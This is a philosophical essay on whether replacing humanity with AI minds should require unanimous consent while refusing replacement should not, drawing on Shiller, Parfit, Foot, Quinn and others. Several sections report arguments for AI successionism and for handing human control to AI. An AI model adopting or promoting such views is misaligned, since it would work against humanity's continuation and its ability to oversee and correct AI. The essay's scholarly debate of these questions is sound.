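# Whether Unanimity Should Be Required for Human Replacement but Not for Refusing It

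## The choice between replacement and refusal

Some people who write about advanced artificial intelligence expect that AI minds could take humanity's place, and a few would welcome it. Replacement means that humanity ends, at once or over generations, and AI minds take its place. Refusal is a collective decision not to carry out replacement, so that humanity continues. On one view of how people should choose between the two, replacement would be legitimate only if every living person agreed to it, while one person's objection would be enough for humanity to continue. This is the one-sided unanimity rule. It is one-sided because those who want humanity to continue need nobody else's agreement.

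An odd consequence of the rule is that one person's vote can keep humanity going even if everyone else, some eight billion people, votes for replacement. This gives everyone a veto over replacement, with no matching power to block humanity's continuation. In an ordinary election between two candidates, votes for either candidate count equally, so anyone who defends the one-sided rule needs to explain why these two options should face such different tests. The rule still has some appeal, because ending humanity over the protest of even a small minority looks like something done to that minority, and most people don't see carrying on that way.

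### What replacement could involve

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human extinction in strictly biological terms, as the point when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Killing everyone would be difficult because human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Even a disaster that brought down the world's institutions would leave survivors unless something else killed them. The collapse of civilisation is therefore not replacement, even if AI systems ran whatever was left.

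Compulsory sterilisation would end humanity without killing anyone. The last humans would live out their lives, and AI minds would inherit the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a population's loss of the ability to reproduce from its extinction, which in this case would come a lifetime later. The loss of reproduction matters more for the choice between replacement and refusal, because once nobody can have children, it is too late to refuse unless some technical rescue is possible.

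People could also choose to stop having children. The philosopher Peter Singer discussed this possibility in a 2010 *New York Times* essay on whether the present generation should be the last. Philosophy News quotes a passage in which he compares a world like ours with one that has no sentient beings, and supposes that everyone agrees to bring about the empty one. If they did, Singer wrote, "No one's rights will be violated", or at least not those of existing people. The National Catholic Register, in an article attacking the essay, quoted a passage in which everyone agrees to be sterilised. Singer concluded that life is worth living for most people, as WORLD's *To breed or not to breed?* records, and he did not recommend any of this.

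Singer's thought experiment does not involve AI, but its stipulation about agreement is close to the one-sided rule. Singer supposes that if everyone agreed, living people would have no complaint about their rights, which makes universal agreement sufficient to remove one kind of objection. A defender of the one-sided rule makes the stronger claim that universal agreement is necessary, so agreement from 99 per cent of people would not be enough.

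How much is wrong with replacement depends heavily on the method. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. The third reason plainly counts against killing everyone. Compulsory sterilisation would avoid the deaths, but it would use force on people's bodies and surely leave many of them in despair. If everyone freely chose not to have children, most of living people's grounds for complaint would disappear, but the people who would otherwise have been born would still never exist. AI successors might remove the second reason, the loss of rational life and civilisation, if they were capable of carrying on a civilisation.

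Voluntary childlessness also needs no collective decision. If nearly everyone chose it, a lone dissenter could not keep the species going. The one-sided rule would let the dissenter stop a joint plan to end humanity, which a private right to have children would not. It would not oblige anyone else to become a parent.

A fourth possibility is that humans survive but AI systems make the decisions that shape the future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a view known as "handoverism", on which humanity lives on and entrusts its direction to AI. Teslo finds it hard to see what part most people's consent would play. The idea caused a public quarrel in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent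 systems, and that executives elsewhere were objecting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account of his own position the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Of these four possibilities, only loss of control falls outside the definition of replacement. People who had lost control might have a very serious complaint, but they and their descendants would still exist. Loss of control is still connected to replacement, because a humanity that had given up control might be unable to enforce a later refusal to be replaced.

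It is harder to say whether people who turn themselves into something else have been replaced. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but its individual members live on as part of a new, posthuman species, and "malignant" if they do not. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, draws a related distinction between successors built from scratch and transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres opposes both, and adds that many people who want the transformation object strongly to successors built from scratch. If an uploaded person is the same person as before, it would be more accurate to say that humans had become AI minds than that AI minds had replaced them. Whether it is the same person is an old dispute about personal identity. The question of unanimity is clearest when the successors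 are new beings.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The idea that artificial successors might be good goes back at least to the AI researchers Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994). Derek Shiller turned it into a compact moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness and the ability to form relationships. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the defects that evolution has given humans, such as ageing, insatiable desires and cruelty. Shiller grants that the claim about consciousness is perhaps the most controversial and does not try to prove it.

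The moral part begins with a principle that many people already believe, which Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being if doing so causes far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice affects who those future people are. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. A large policy, such as one on energy, changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people come to exist. People born into a damaged climate cannot say that a cleaner policy would have made them better off, since they would never have been born under it. Many of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain.

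From there Shiller moves to the Future Beneficence Principle. If we could make the lives of later generations much better by a sacrifice that is small in comparison, we should make it, again even if this changes who will exist. Shiller offers two reasons for thinking that anyone who accepts the principle about harm should accept the principle about benefit:

- It is hard to find a difference between them that would matter. One might appeal to the distinction between doing and allowing, which Shiller considers "highly suspect". Or one might say that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But if our choice settles who will exist, there is hardly anyone in particular whose well-being we lower or raise. A ban on lowering well-being can then only be a ban on choosing the future with less of it, and Shiller expects the duty to choose the future with more to be just as strong.
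- Most policies with large effects on the future do some good and some harm. If the harms counted and the benefits did not, we might have to reject policies that were clearly good on the whole.

Shiller compares the choice between replacement and refusal with the one prospective parents face under Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which they should select the child, of those they could have, whose life they expect to go best. Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible and that well-designed artificial lives could come much closer. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and the same stock would support better lives if it went to artificial creatures. So once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the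 resources to them. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller answers the objection that imperfection makes life deeper by saying that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Improving humans through medicine or genetics would probably be harder than starting afresh, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. Artificial creatures could also be more diverse than people, and if the human species has value of its own, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it. This last suggestion concedes more than it seems to, because humanity would not have ended in a world with a few thousand humans. A vote between replacement and refusal would leave out that option.

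Shiller writes that the proposal is not "a justification for forcibly bringing about such a change" against the wishes of people now alive, and it does not call for anyone's suicide. Extinction could come by generational replacement or by a gradual decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. This restraint follows from the principle, which applies only when we would lose comparatively little. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. He also does not claim that we are obliged to replace ourselves. A right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children, and he concludes only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

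Given the disclaimer, the argument concerns what it would be good for people to choose and leaves open how they should choose it. Shiller does not say whether "the wishes of currently existing people" means the wishes of all of them or of most. A defender of the one-sided rule takes it to mean all. The condition about what the last humans would lose is also weaker than it needs to be, at least as Shiller spells it out. Comfort and company in old age are one measure of that loss, but someone who wants grandchildren, or who cares whether there are people in a thousand years, would lose much more.

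Shiller accepts that a sceptic may treat the paper as a reason to give up one of its premises, and names three grounds for doing so: doubt that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever know we had made them, the belief that human value cannot easily be replaced, and the view that we owe little to future generations. The doubt about minds may be the most practical of these. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* illustrates it with a world populated only by brilliant but unconscious machines, each making great advances in its field. It is not clear that such a world would contain much of value, and if it would not, the case for stepping aside for it fails.

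### Successionists and their critics

Since Shiller wrote, the view has gained a name and a following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. The reporter attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", organised by the market researcher Dan Faggella, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some attendees hoped to merge with machines. One researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Successionists also differ about means, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and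 destruction but are open to a digital species replacing humanity.

Critics at the symposium included Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, who said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. The Vox reporter objects that value is always value to someone, so the claim that AI minds would be "more valuable" than humans leaves open who is doing the valuing. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the view has caught on because it casts people close to AI development as heroes on the right side of history, which relieves the acute tension they feel about their work. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on whether Shiller's argument is sound.

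Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a more reluctant position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, and they propose artificial successors only as a fallback if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity anyway. In that case, people could no longer choose for humanity to continue, and a single objector who blocked the successors would save nobody. Requiring unanimity for replacement but not for refusal therefore makes sense only where humanity can continue.

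### Four rules for the same vote

Imagine 100 voters, of whom 60 favour replacement and 40 favour refusal. The result depends on the rule.

| Rule | Votes that replacement needs | Votes that refusal needs | Result at 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 51 | Replacement |
| Unanimity for replacement | 100 | 1 | Refusal |
| Unanimity for refusal | 1 | 100 | Replacement |
| Unanimity for both | 100 | 100 | No result, although one of the two will happen |

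The one-sided rule requires unanimity to replace humanity but not to refuse replacement. Its mirror image requires unanimity to refuse, so humanity would need everyone's agreement to go on, and one person could insist on its end. Hardly anyone defends this second rule, but it is a useful comparison because it requires unanimity just as strictly. Neither rule is neutral between the options, since swapping the options' names turns each rule into the other instead of only swapping the results.

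Requiring unanimity for both replacement and refusal cannot settle the choice when voters disagree, even though it seems an even-handed way to respect everyone's agreement. Friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can go home, but these voters have no third option, because humanity will either continue or end. If the rule does not decide which, something else will. The people building the successors might press ahead while the others argue, or nobody might build anything and people would go on having children. Either way, the outcome will not have received the 100 votes the rule required.

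A unanimity rule therefore always needs a default, the outcome that takes effect if voters do not reach the required agreement. The default is refusal under the one-sided rule and replacement under its mirror image. A simple majority rule needs a default only for a 50 to 50 tie, but under either one-sided rule the default takes effect unless everyone votes against it. Each rule therefore gives the same result whether the split is 60 to 40, 99 to 1, or 1 to 99.

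Eight billion people will not all agree, and Faggella and Carson could not produce complete agreement even in a single room. Whoever picks the default therefore picks the outcome in practice. The usual defence of the one-sided rule is that something as momentous as replacement should not happen without everyone's consent. This defence is incomplete, because the continuation of humanity for thousands of generations is momentous too, and nobody proposes to put that to a unanimous vote. The defender still needs a reason why humanity should survive, rather than be replaced, when people disagree.

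## Why consent might be needed on one side only

One reason to let humanity survive when people disagree is that replacement would be done to people, and each of them could refuse it. An objector would then be withholding permission that nobody else can give, not just voting for the losing side. "Consent" covers both voting and giving permission. Miller, in *Consent*, notes that the word has ancient links with consensus and can mean either a person's active agreement or passive acquiescence.

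### Votes and waivers

If enough people vote for replacement, their decision overrides everyone who voted against it. A waiver is consent by which one person gives up a claim against being treated in some way. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes such consent as releasing other people from duties. If Ann lends Ben her bicycle, she releases him from his duty to leave it alone, which her neighbours could not have done, however many of them agreed.

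Wenar and Cruft (2025), in *Supplement to Rights*, analyze a computer owner's rights using terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The owner has a claim against other people's using the computer, a power to waive that claim, and an immunity, which means that other people cannot alter the claim. Because of this immunity, no number of people waiving their own claims can change anyone else's. Waldron (2000), in *Votes as Powers*, applies Hohfeld's terms to the right to vote. Unlike waivers, enough votes together can change the position of people who voted against the result.

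Silence also counts differently in a vote than in a request for permission. Someone who stays home on election day usually leaves the decision to the others, but someone who never answers a request for permission has not given it. Silence can sometimes count as consent, though. In *Ballots as Signatures*, Ward borrows an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons in which a chairperson asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. Silence counts as agreement there because objecting is easy and does the objector no great harm. It could hardly count as agreement to the end of humanity, if only because many people would never hear the question.

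Children are a further difficulty. An election can have a minimum voting age, but a child too young to consent still has claims. In medicine, a proxy can decide for a patient who cannot. About a quarter of people alive are under fifteen, so unanimous replacement would require parents to waive some two billion claims that are not their own, and it is doubtful that their authority goes that far.

People who lose a vote on replacement might have consented to the result by taking part. Ward, writing about the duty to obey the law, denies that voting and consenting necessarily go together. Whether a ballot amounts to consent depends on what people in that society take voting to mean, and Ward thinks that voters often consent by default unless they can signal otherwise. So if everyone entered a referendum on replacement on the understanding that the majority would decide, the losers might have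 waived their claims in advance. But a person who boycotted the referendum would have waived nothing, so the majority's authority would rest on unanimous agreement to hold the vote.

Counting votes also gives no reason to favour humanity's survival, even if the vote must be unanimous. Ward quotes the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who accepted only unanimous direct democracy as legitimate and observed that under it "a single negative vote defeats any motion". One voter can therefore block replacement if the motion is for replacement, but can block humanity's survival if the motion is for humanity to continue, as under the mirror-image rule. Waivers are less sensitive to wording. Ben needs Ann's permission to take the bicycle but nobody's permission to leave it where it is, however the question is phrased.

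### Agreeing to surgery

LSU Law's *Informed Consent* describes medical care, especially surgery, as the most intrusive thing one private person may do to another, and says it requires the patient's permission as well as a licence from society. No permission is needed to forgo an operation. If the patient declines, the surgeon does not operate, even if the surgeon's colleagues and the patient's whole family want the operation.

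The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts a patient's veto over treatment with democratic voting. A central defence of democracy is that large groups tend to judge well. In medicine, a single patient with no training can overrule many physicians, so the veto cannot be justified by the patient being more likely to be right. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that everyone else in the room thinks necessary. A defender of the one-sided rule can likewise accept that a lone objector to replacement might be badly wrong about the merits of AI successors.

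Patients also have a right to refuse an operation but no matching right to have one. *Bioethics*, a casebook, quotes the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1914 that every competent adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The casebook also records that patients have no right to choose treatment that would harm them or that lies outside standard practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of waiting lists for organs, which can be perfectly fair even though some patients on them demand the next organ.

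Even a poorly informed refusal can count. Suppose a patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it. Under present practice, doctors still may not strap the patient down and operate. If the patient had agreed because of a similar misunderstanding, the agreement might well have been invalid. In the same way, a refusal of replacement would still count if it rested on a mistaken idea of AI minds, but an agreement based on such a mistake might be invalid.

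With surgery as the model, a defender of the one-sided rule can argue as follows:

1. Each living person has a claim against being replaced.
2. Only that person can waive the claim.
3. Replacement ends humanity as a whole, so it cannot go ahead for some people and spare the others. It infringes every claim that its holder has not waived.
4. Replacement is therefore permissible only if everyone waives.
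5. Refusal infringes no claim of this kind, because nobody has a claim to have humanity replaced.
6. Refusal therefore needs no waiver from anyone.

The argument does not depend on humans being better than AI minds, but it does assume that replacement is something people do rather than let happen. Unanimity is needed because replacement affects every claim at once. An ordinary operation affects one patient, so one waiver is enough. If doctors could give a drug to a town of 10,000 people only by putting it in the water supply, the same principle would require all 10,000 to agree, because even if 9,999 wanted the drug, the doctors would be medicating the last person without permission.

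Examples from medicine suggest that people do not need anyone else's consent to refuse, even when others lose a great deal as a result. If no one will volunteer for a risky trial, a drug that would have helped many people may never exist. Those people have lost something important, but nobody needed their consent to stay out of the trial. Similarly, someone who declines to donate a kidney may leave a stranger to die, but the stranger had no claim to the kidney.

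The claim is not absolute, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the requirement applies when the intervention is substantial and nobody else is in severe danger. Towns put fluoride in drinking water over the protests of some residents, and most people regard that as too minor to need everyone's permission. Replacement is certainly not minor, but the condition about danger to others is more troublesome for the defender, because a large enough threat to third parties could override a refusal. The step from "everyone has a claim" to "everyone must waive it" therefore holds only if no opposing consideration is strong enough to justify infringing the claims of those who refuse.

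### Four owners and one house

Suppose four sisters inherit a house. Three want to demolish it and build flats, and the fourth wants to keep it. The argument about waivers seems to apply, because each sister owns a share and the others cannot give hers away. Demolition would therefore need all four to agree.

But the fourth sister's refusal also binds the others. They own the land as much as she does, yet they cannot build on it, and much of their money is tied up in a building they do not want. A patient who refuses surgery, by contrast, takes away nothing that belongs to the surgeon. Because a co-owner's refusal restricts the other owners, it is often not final in law. In many countries the three sisters could go to court, which could divide the property or order a sale and share out the money. If the property were sold, the buyer might well demolish the house.

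Neither remedy fully applies to humanity. No outsider could buy humanity's future and pay the objectors their share of the price. Division is more promising, since humans could keep some of the Earth's resources and AI minds could have others, perhaps in places where humans cannot easily live. This would be a form of refusing replacement, because humanity would continue. People who want AI minds to flourish would get much of what they want, although Shiller would presumably see the human share as a waste.

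If humanity's future is like a body, one objector should be able to stop replacement. If it is like the sisters' house, the objector has a serious interest, but so do the people on the other side. Replacement would affect almost everyone's plans and hopes, but that alone does not give everyone a veto. Elections and wars can also change people's lives completely, and no one has a personal veto over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways of looking for cancer without asking the patient. Examining a man's testicles is a grave wrong, whereas looking at a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not violate his consent at all. The two examinations might interfere equally little with his plans. The main difference seems to be that the first involves touching and scrutinising a sensitive part of his body. A veto of the medical kind therefore comes from what someone does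 to a person's body.

How closely replacement resembles surgery depends on the method. Killing people or sterilising them by force is an assault on their bodies, and everyone else's agreement doesn't excuse it, so one unwilling victim is enough to make the plan wrong. The argument about waivers is most convincing in these cases.

Voluntary childlessness is very different. If everyone except one woman decides not to have children, humanity will end despite her protest, but nobody will have touched her or violated any claim of hers like a patient's. The one-sided rule implies that she has a right to stop a joint plan to bring this about. If she does, that right must have some other source.

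Gradual displacement falls between these two cases. Imagine that nobody interferes with the objectors' bodies, but land and energy pass to AI minds until no human community can support itself. Resources are more like the house. People who favour replacement could give up their own share, but it is hard to see how they could give up the objectors' share. An objector who needs farmland to feed her children has a strong claim to it, but a childless objector of eighty who will die before the displacement begins needs none of it. She may care very much that there should be people in a thousand years, but others share that future, and some of them want it to go differently.

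Comparing humanity's future to a body justifies the one-sided rule only for methods of replacement that do something to each person. Comparing it to a jointly owned house covers every method, even the gentlest, but it also gives people who want replacement a stake, and so a claim against refusal. The argument about waivers supports the one-sided rule most securely against forcible replacement. To apply the rule to a peaceful plan, a defender needs to show that a stake in keeping something counts for more than a stake in changing it.

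Consent might be needed for replacement but not for refusing it, because refusal takes little from most of those who wanted replacement. They keep their lives and their bodies. They remain free not to have children, and refusal alone does not forbid them to build AI minds that live alongside humans. They do lose a future they hoped for, and perhaps the purpose of their life's work. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, notes a popular view that rights rest on people's interests, and on that view a loss this large should count for something. But the interest that refusal frustrates is largely an interest in what happens to other people. A man may badly want his brother to have an operation, and may be right that his brother should, without having any claim that it take place. This comparison is weakest for someone who thinks of AI minds as her own descendants and believes that they cannot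 flourish unless humans make room. She loses something closer to what the eighty-year-old objector would lose under replacement.

### If everyone agreed

Someone can accept the one-sided rule and still think replacement would be wrong even if every living person agreed to it, just as a surgeon might refuse to perform a pointless amputation that the patient had requested.

Ward summarises four conditions, due to the philosopher Keith Hyams, under which apparent consent is not valid. The person's alternatives may be too unpalatable, especially because of coercion. The person may also not understand what they are agreeing to, lack the general competence to consent, or lack the authority to consent to that particular thing. If eight billion people agreed to be replaced because machines had already made human life unbearable, their consent would fail under the first condition. If they agreed because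 they wrongly believed that the machines were conscious, it would fail under the second. It is harder to say whether anyone has the authority to agree to the end of humanity, because that may involve more than the claims of people now alive.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) supposes that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly.

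Some pessimists would answer no to both questions, because they think most lives contain too much suffering to impose on anyone. Parfit is more interested in optimists who give the same answers. They think life is worth living but accept two principles. The first, the Narrow Telic Principle, is that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. The second, the Narrow Deontic Principle, is that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. The people who live for a thousand years are glad of it, and the people who would have come after them never exist, so they cannot be worse off. If both principles are right, the end of human history in this case is neither bad nor wrong.

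Parfit calls the principles "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. He thinks the outcome is bad mainly because of what later people could achieve in the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. He uses a smaller case to show that the principles fail in general. Clare knows that a child she conceives now would have a disease that kills at forty, while a child she conceived two months later would live to eighty. Conceiving now would not make things worse for her child, who would otherwise never have existed and whose life is likely to be well worth living. Most people still think she ought to wait. If they are right, an act can be wrong even if it is worse for no one.

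This refutes the general principle but does not settle the thousand-year case. Clare will have one child either way, whereas in the thousand-year case people choose between creating a great many more people and creating none. Parfit says that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions. He also proposes that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. In the thousand-year case the alternative is worse for everyone alive, because having children would mean giving up about nine hundred years of life. So his proposal does not imply that their choice not to have them is wrong. It might imply that a unanimous replacement was wrong if people gained almost nothing from it and what came afterwards was much worse than a human future.

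One can also think that the end of humanity would be bad but not wrong. Parfit discusses the philosopher David Boonin, who accepts that an act can make things go much worse without being worse for anyone, but holds that such an act cannot be wrong. Boonin compares such acts to a rich person's failure to give a fairly small sum that would save a distant child. He observes that most people think giving would be better but do not think it wrong to keep the money. Someone with this view could regret a unanimous choice of replacement without thinking that anyone had a duty to vote against it.

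### What the living may owe the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), the philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that human extinction would wrong the dead even if everyone alive agreed to it. They address people who accept the No Complainants Claim, that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists at some time, which includes people who have died. Many of our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", and Kaczmarek and Beard hold that we would wrong them by making those sacrifices less worthwhile.

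In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard give the example of a liver transplant. Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no obligation to help, gives him part of his liver and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Many people would say that Jeff wronged Michael, even though the liver was by then Jeff's to use. The general principle, as they restate it, is that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably judging that it will let a beneficiary achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs that person by failing to promote that good.

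If this is right, no vote of the living could remove every complaint against replacement, because the dead also have claims and cannot waive them.

Finneron-Burns's two main criticisms, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), are that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument rests on the unsupported assumptions that people benefit from being brought into existence and that this benefit matters. Kaczmarek and Beard also answer her objection to their claim that a person who makes a sacrifice entrusts the beneficiary with a duty. She argues that trust requires a prior agreement, which nobody can have with ancestors. If someone gives the neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children, she says, the neighbours betray no trust by spending it on a new kitchen.

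Kaczmarek and Beard think that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust but may have an adequate excuse. The giver expected them to respond to the reasons that the gift created, and this kind of trust needs no agreement. Kaczmarek and Beard also think that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, rather than being simply worthwhile or not, and that how far we must go to make it so depends partly on how much we would have to give up. They point out that most people think we can harm a child by creating a miserable life, so it would be arbitrary to deny that we can benefit one by creating a good life. They add that people now alive are grateful to those who helped to prevent nuclear war during the Cold War, although many of us would never have been born if such a war had happened.

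The answer about existence is fairly persuasive, but the answer about degrees creates a new problem. If it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile, a couple who stop at two children, when a third would have had a good life, have the same kind of reason not to stop. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that the couple's own interests easily outweigh this reason. But then the duty to ancestors looks weak, one that people may usually set aside, and it is less clear that it could forbid something that all eight billion people wanted.

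Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody can oblige others to sacrifice more than they did themselves. Michael gave up ten years of life, but nobody in history has given up nine hundred, so by this limit the people in Parfit's case may not owe it to anyone to give up their long lives. Continuing humanity through ordinary replacement, by contrast, would be a small sacrifice for most people, many of whom want children anyway. The dead would therefore have a stronger complaint against a casual decision to end humanity than against Parfit's thousand-year lives.

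AI successors might realise some of the benefits that the dead worked for. A mathematician who worked through illness to finish a proof might be content for artificial minds to build on it. The people who risked their lives to fight smallpox presumably hoped to protect human bodies, and AI minds would not benefit from that. How badly replacement would treat the dead therefore depends on what they were trying to achieve.

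### Who must accept unanimous replacement

Torres, the critic of successionism, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that everything bad about extinction lies in the process, which causes suffering and cuts lives short. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, because of what will then never exist or be finished. Torres holds a version of the equivalence view.

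People who hold an equivalence view have the strongest reason to think unanimity sufficient. If everyone freely stops having children and nobody suffers for it, equivalence theorists have nothing to object to. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position through contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On that view, only two of the four reasons she lists against extinction can count, the two about harm to existing people. But universal agreement does not guarantee a painless process. The last generation might agree at thirty and be desperately lonely at eighty. Because they consented, they might have no complaint against one another, but their loneliness would still be bad, and an equivalence theorist who cares about outcomes would have to count it.

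Further-loss theorists do not have to accept unanimity as sufficient. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy in itself, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be among the greatest crimes imaginable. Parfit also thinks that the loss of future people would probably be very much worse than their existence. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, instead locates the loss in long cultural projects, such as science, that humanity has barely begun. Knutzen thinks that past injustice gives people reasons to make amends, but not a reason to keep the species going. That reason must come from things that make life worth living, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty.

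Fanciullo (2024), in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, argues against explanations that give humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives. If the reasons to prevent extinction come from welfare alone, replacement by minds with better lives could leave nothing to regret. Some longtermists use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, so they would not count replacement by such descendants as human extinction. Further-loss theorists can therefore disagree about a unanimous vote for replacement. One who values the human species itself would think it a terrible mistake, while one who values knowledge might not mind, provided that the successors carried on the work and that it does not matter who finishes it.

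## Doing harm and allowing harm

The argument about waivers assumed that replacement is something people would do to one another, whereas refusal only leaves something undone. Many philosophers think this difference matters even when the results are equally bad. They accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, according to which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing a similar harm. Someone who buys a winter coat instead of giving the money to a famine charity may let a stranger die. Philippa Foot points out in *Killing and Letting Die* that we do not think this is as bad as murdering someone to pay for the coat.

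The doctrine applies only to comparisons between cases that are otherwise alike. It is therefore consistent with the view that parents who let their child starve act appallingly and that a person who kills in self-defence may do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that the distinction is also separate from intention. A driver who accidentally hits and kills a pedestrian does harm without intending it. A man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it.

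If replacement does harm and refusal merely allows a loss, the doctrine of doing and allowing harm could explain why replacement should require unanimity and refusal should not. This explanation would not depend on humans being worth more than AI minds.

### Two rescues and a boulder

Foot compares two cases in which rescuers are hurrying by jeep to save five people from drowning in a rising tide. In Rescue I, the rescuers hear of one more person in danger elsewhere and have no time to save him as well. In Rescue II, a man is stuck on a narrow road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases, one person dies and five live if the jeep keeps going. Yet most people think that the rescuers may leave the first man to die but may not run over the second.

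Foot explains this by asking what sequence of events leads to the death. The man in Rescue I dies of whatever was already threatening him. The man on the road is in no danger until the rescuers start a new fatal sequence. Foot connects this to people's rights against interference and the rights to help that they sometimes have. Interfering with someone typically takes more to justify than withholding help. It makes no difference that the rescuers do not want the man dead. Foot thinks we also may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even though the poisoning is only a side effect.

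Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, also defends the doctrine through rights, but draws the line between action and inaction. On his account, agency is positive when a person's most direct contribution to a harm is an action, and negative when it is a failure to prevent the harm. The action can belong to an object working on the person's behalf. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits a man tied to the track, but lets it keep going because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the man. By the same reasoning, a company that left its machines running because it wanted what they were doing would exercise positive agency in any harm they caused, even if nobody there acted.

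Quinn also explains why rights against harm should be the stronger kind. Suppose others were allowed to destroy a person's body whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. His wishes would never decide what happened to it, because the balance of gains and losses would already have done so. His body would in effect belong to the community. If his body is his own, his wishes about it must sometimes prevail over other people's greater needs. Consent enters the doctrine because a right against harm makes it wrong to harm the holder unless he wishes it, so he can permit surgery that would otherwise be an assault.

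One objection to Quinn is that he shows only that people need some strong rights over their bodies. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder remarks that one could equally give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to answer this objection by explaining what it means for something to belong to a person. She imagines that Bob has a snakebite and must get to hospital, while Victor is trapped below a slope. Bob may decline to park his car in front of a boulder rolling towards Victor, but he may not clear his own route by pushing a boulder down onto Victor.

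Woollard argues that if Victor's body belongs to him, others must not damage it without his consent or be entitled to use it whenever they need it. A ban on doing harm provides the first protection, and a permission to allow harm provides the second. A rule that treated doing and allowing harm alike would protect Victor from Bob's boulder only if it also required him to shield others from boulders with his own body.

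Ownership can even determine whether someone does harm or allows it. Suppose a parked car stands between the boulder and Victor, and Bob drives it away. If the car is Bob's, he has withdrawn his own help and merely allows Victor's death. If the car is Victor's, Bob has removed Victor's own protection, which Woollard counts as doing harm.

### From the doctrine to the one-sided rule

A defender of the one-sided rule can now argue:

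1. In ordinary circumstances, it is wrong to do serious harm to people who have not consented to it.
2. Allowing people to suffer a loss does not ordinarily require their consent.
3. Replacement does serious harm to living people.
4. Refusal harms nobody, though it may allow some people to go without something good.
5. Replacement therefore needs the consent of everyone it harms, and refusal needs nobody's.
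6. Replacement harms everyone alive.
7. Replacement therefore needs everyone's consent.

The doctrine supports the claims about consent. Woollard gives the example of a person with a spare umbrella next to someone caught in a rainstorm. Keeping the umbrella is unkind, but it does not infringe the stranded person's authority over her own body, so it does not require her permission.

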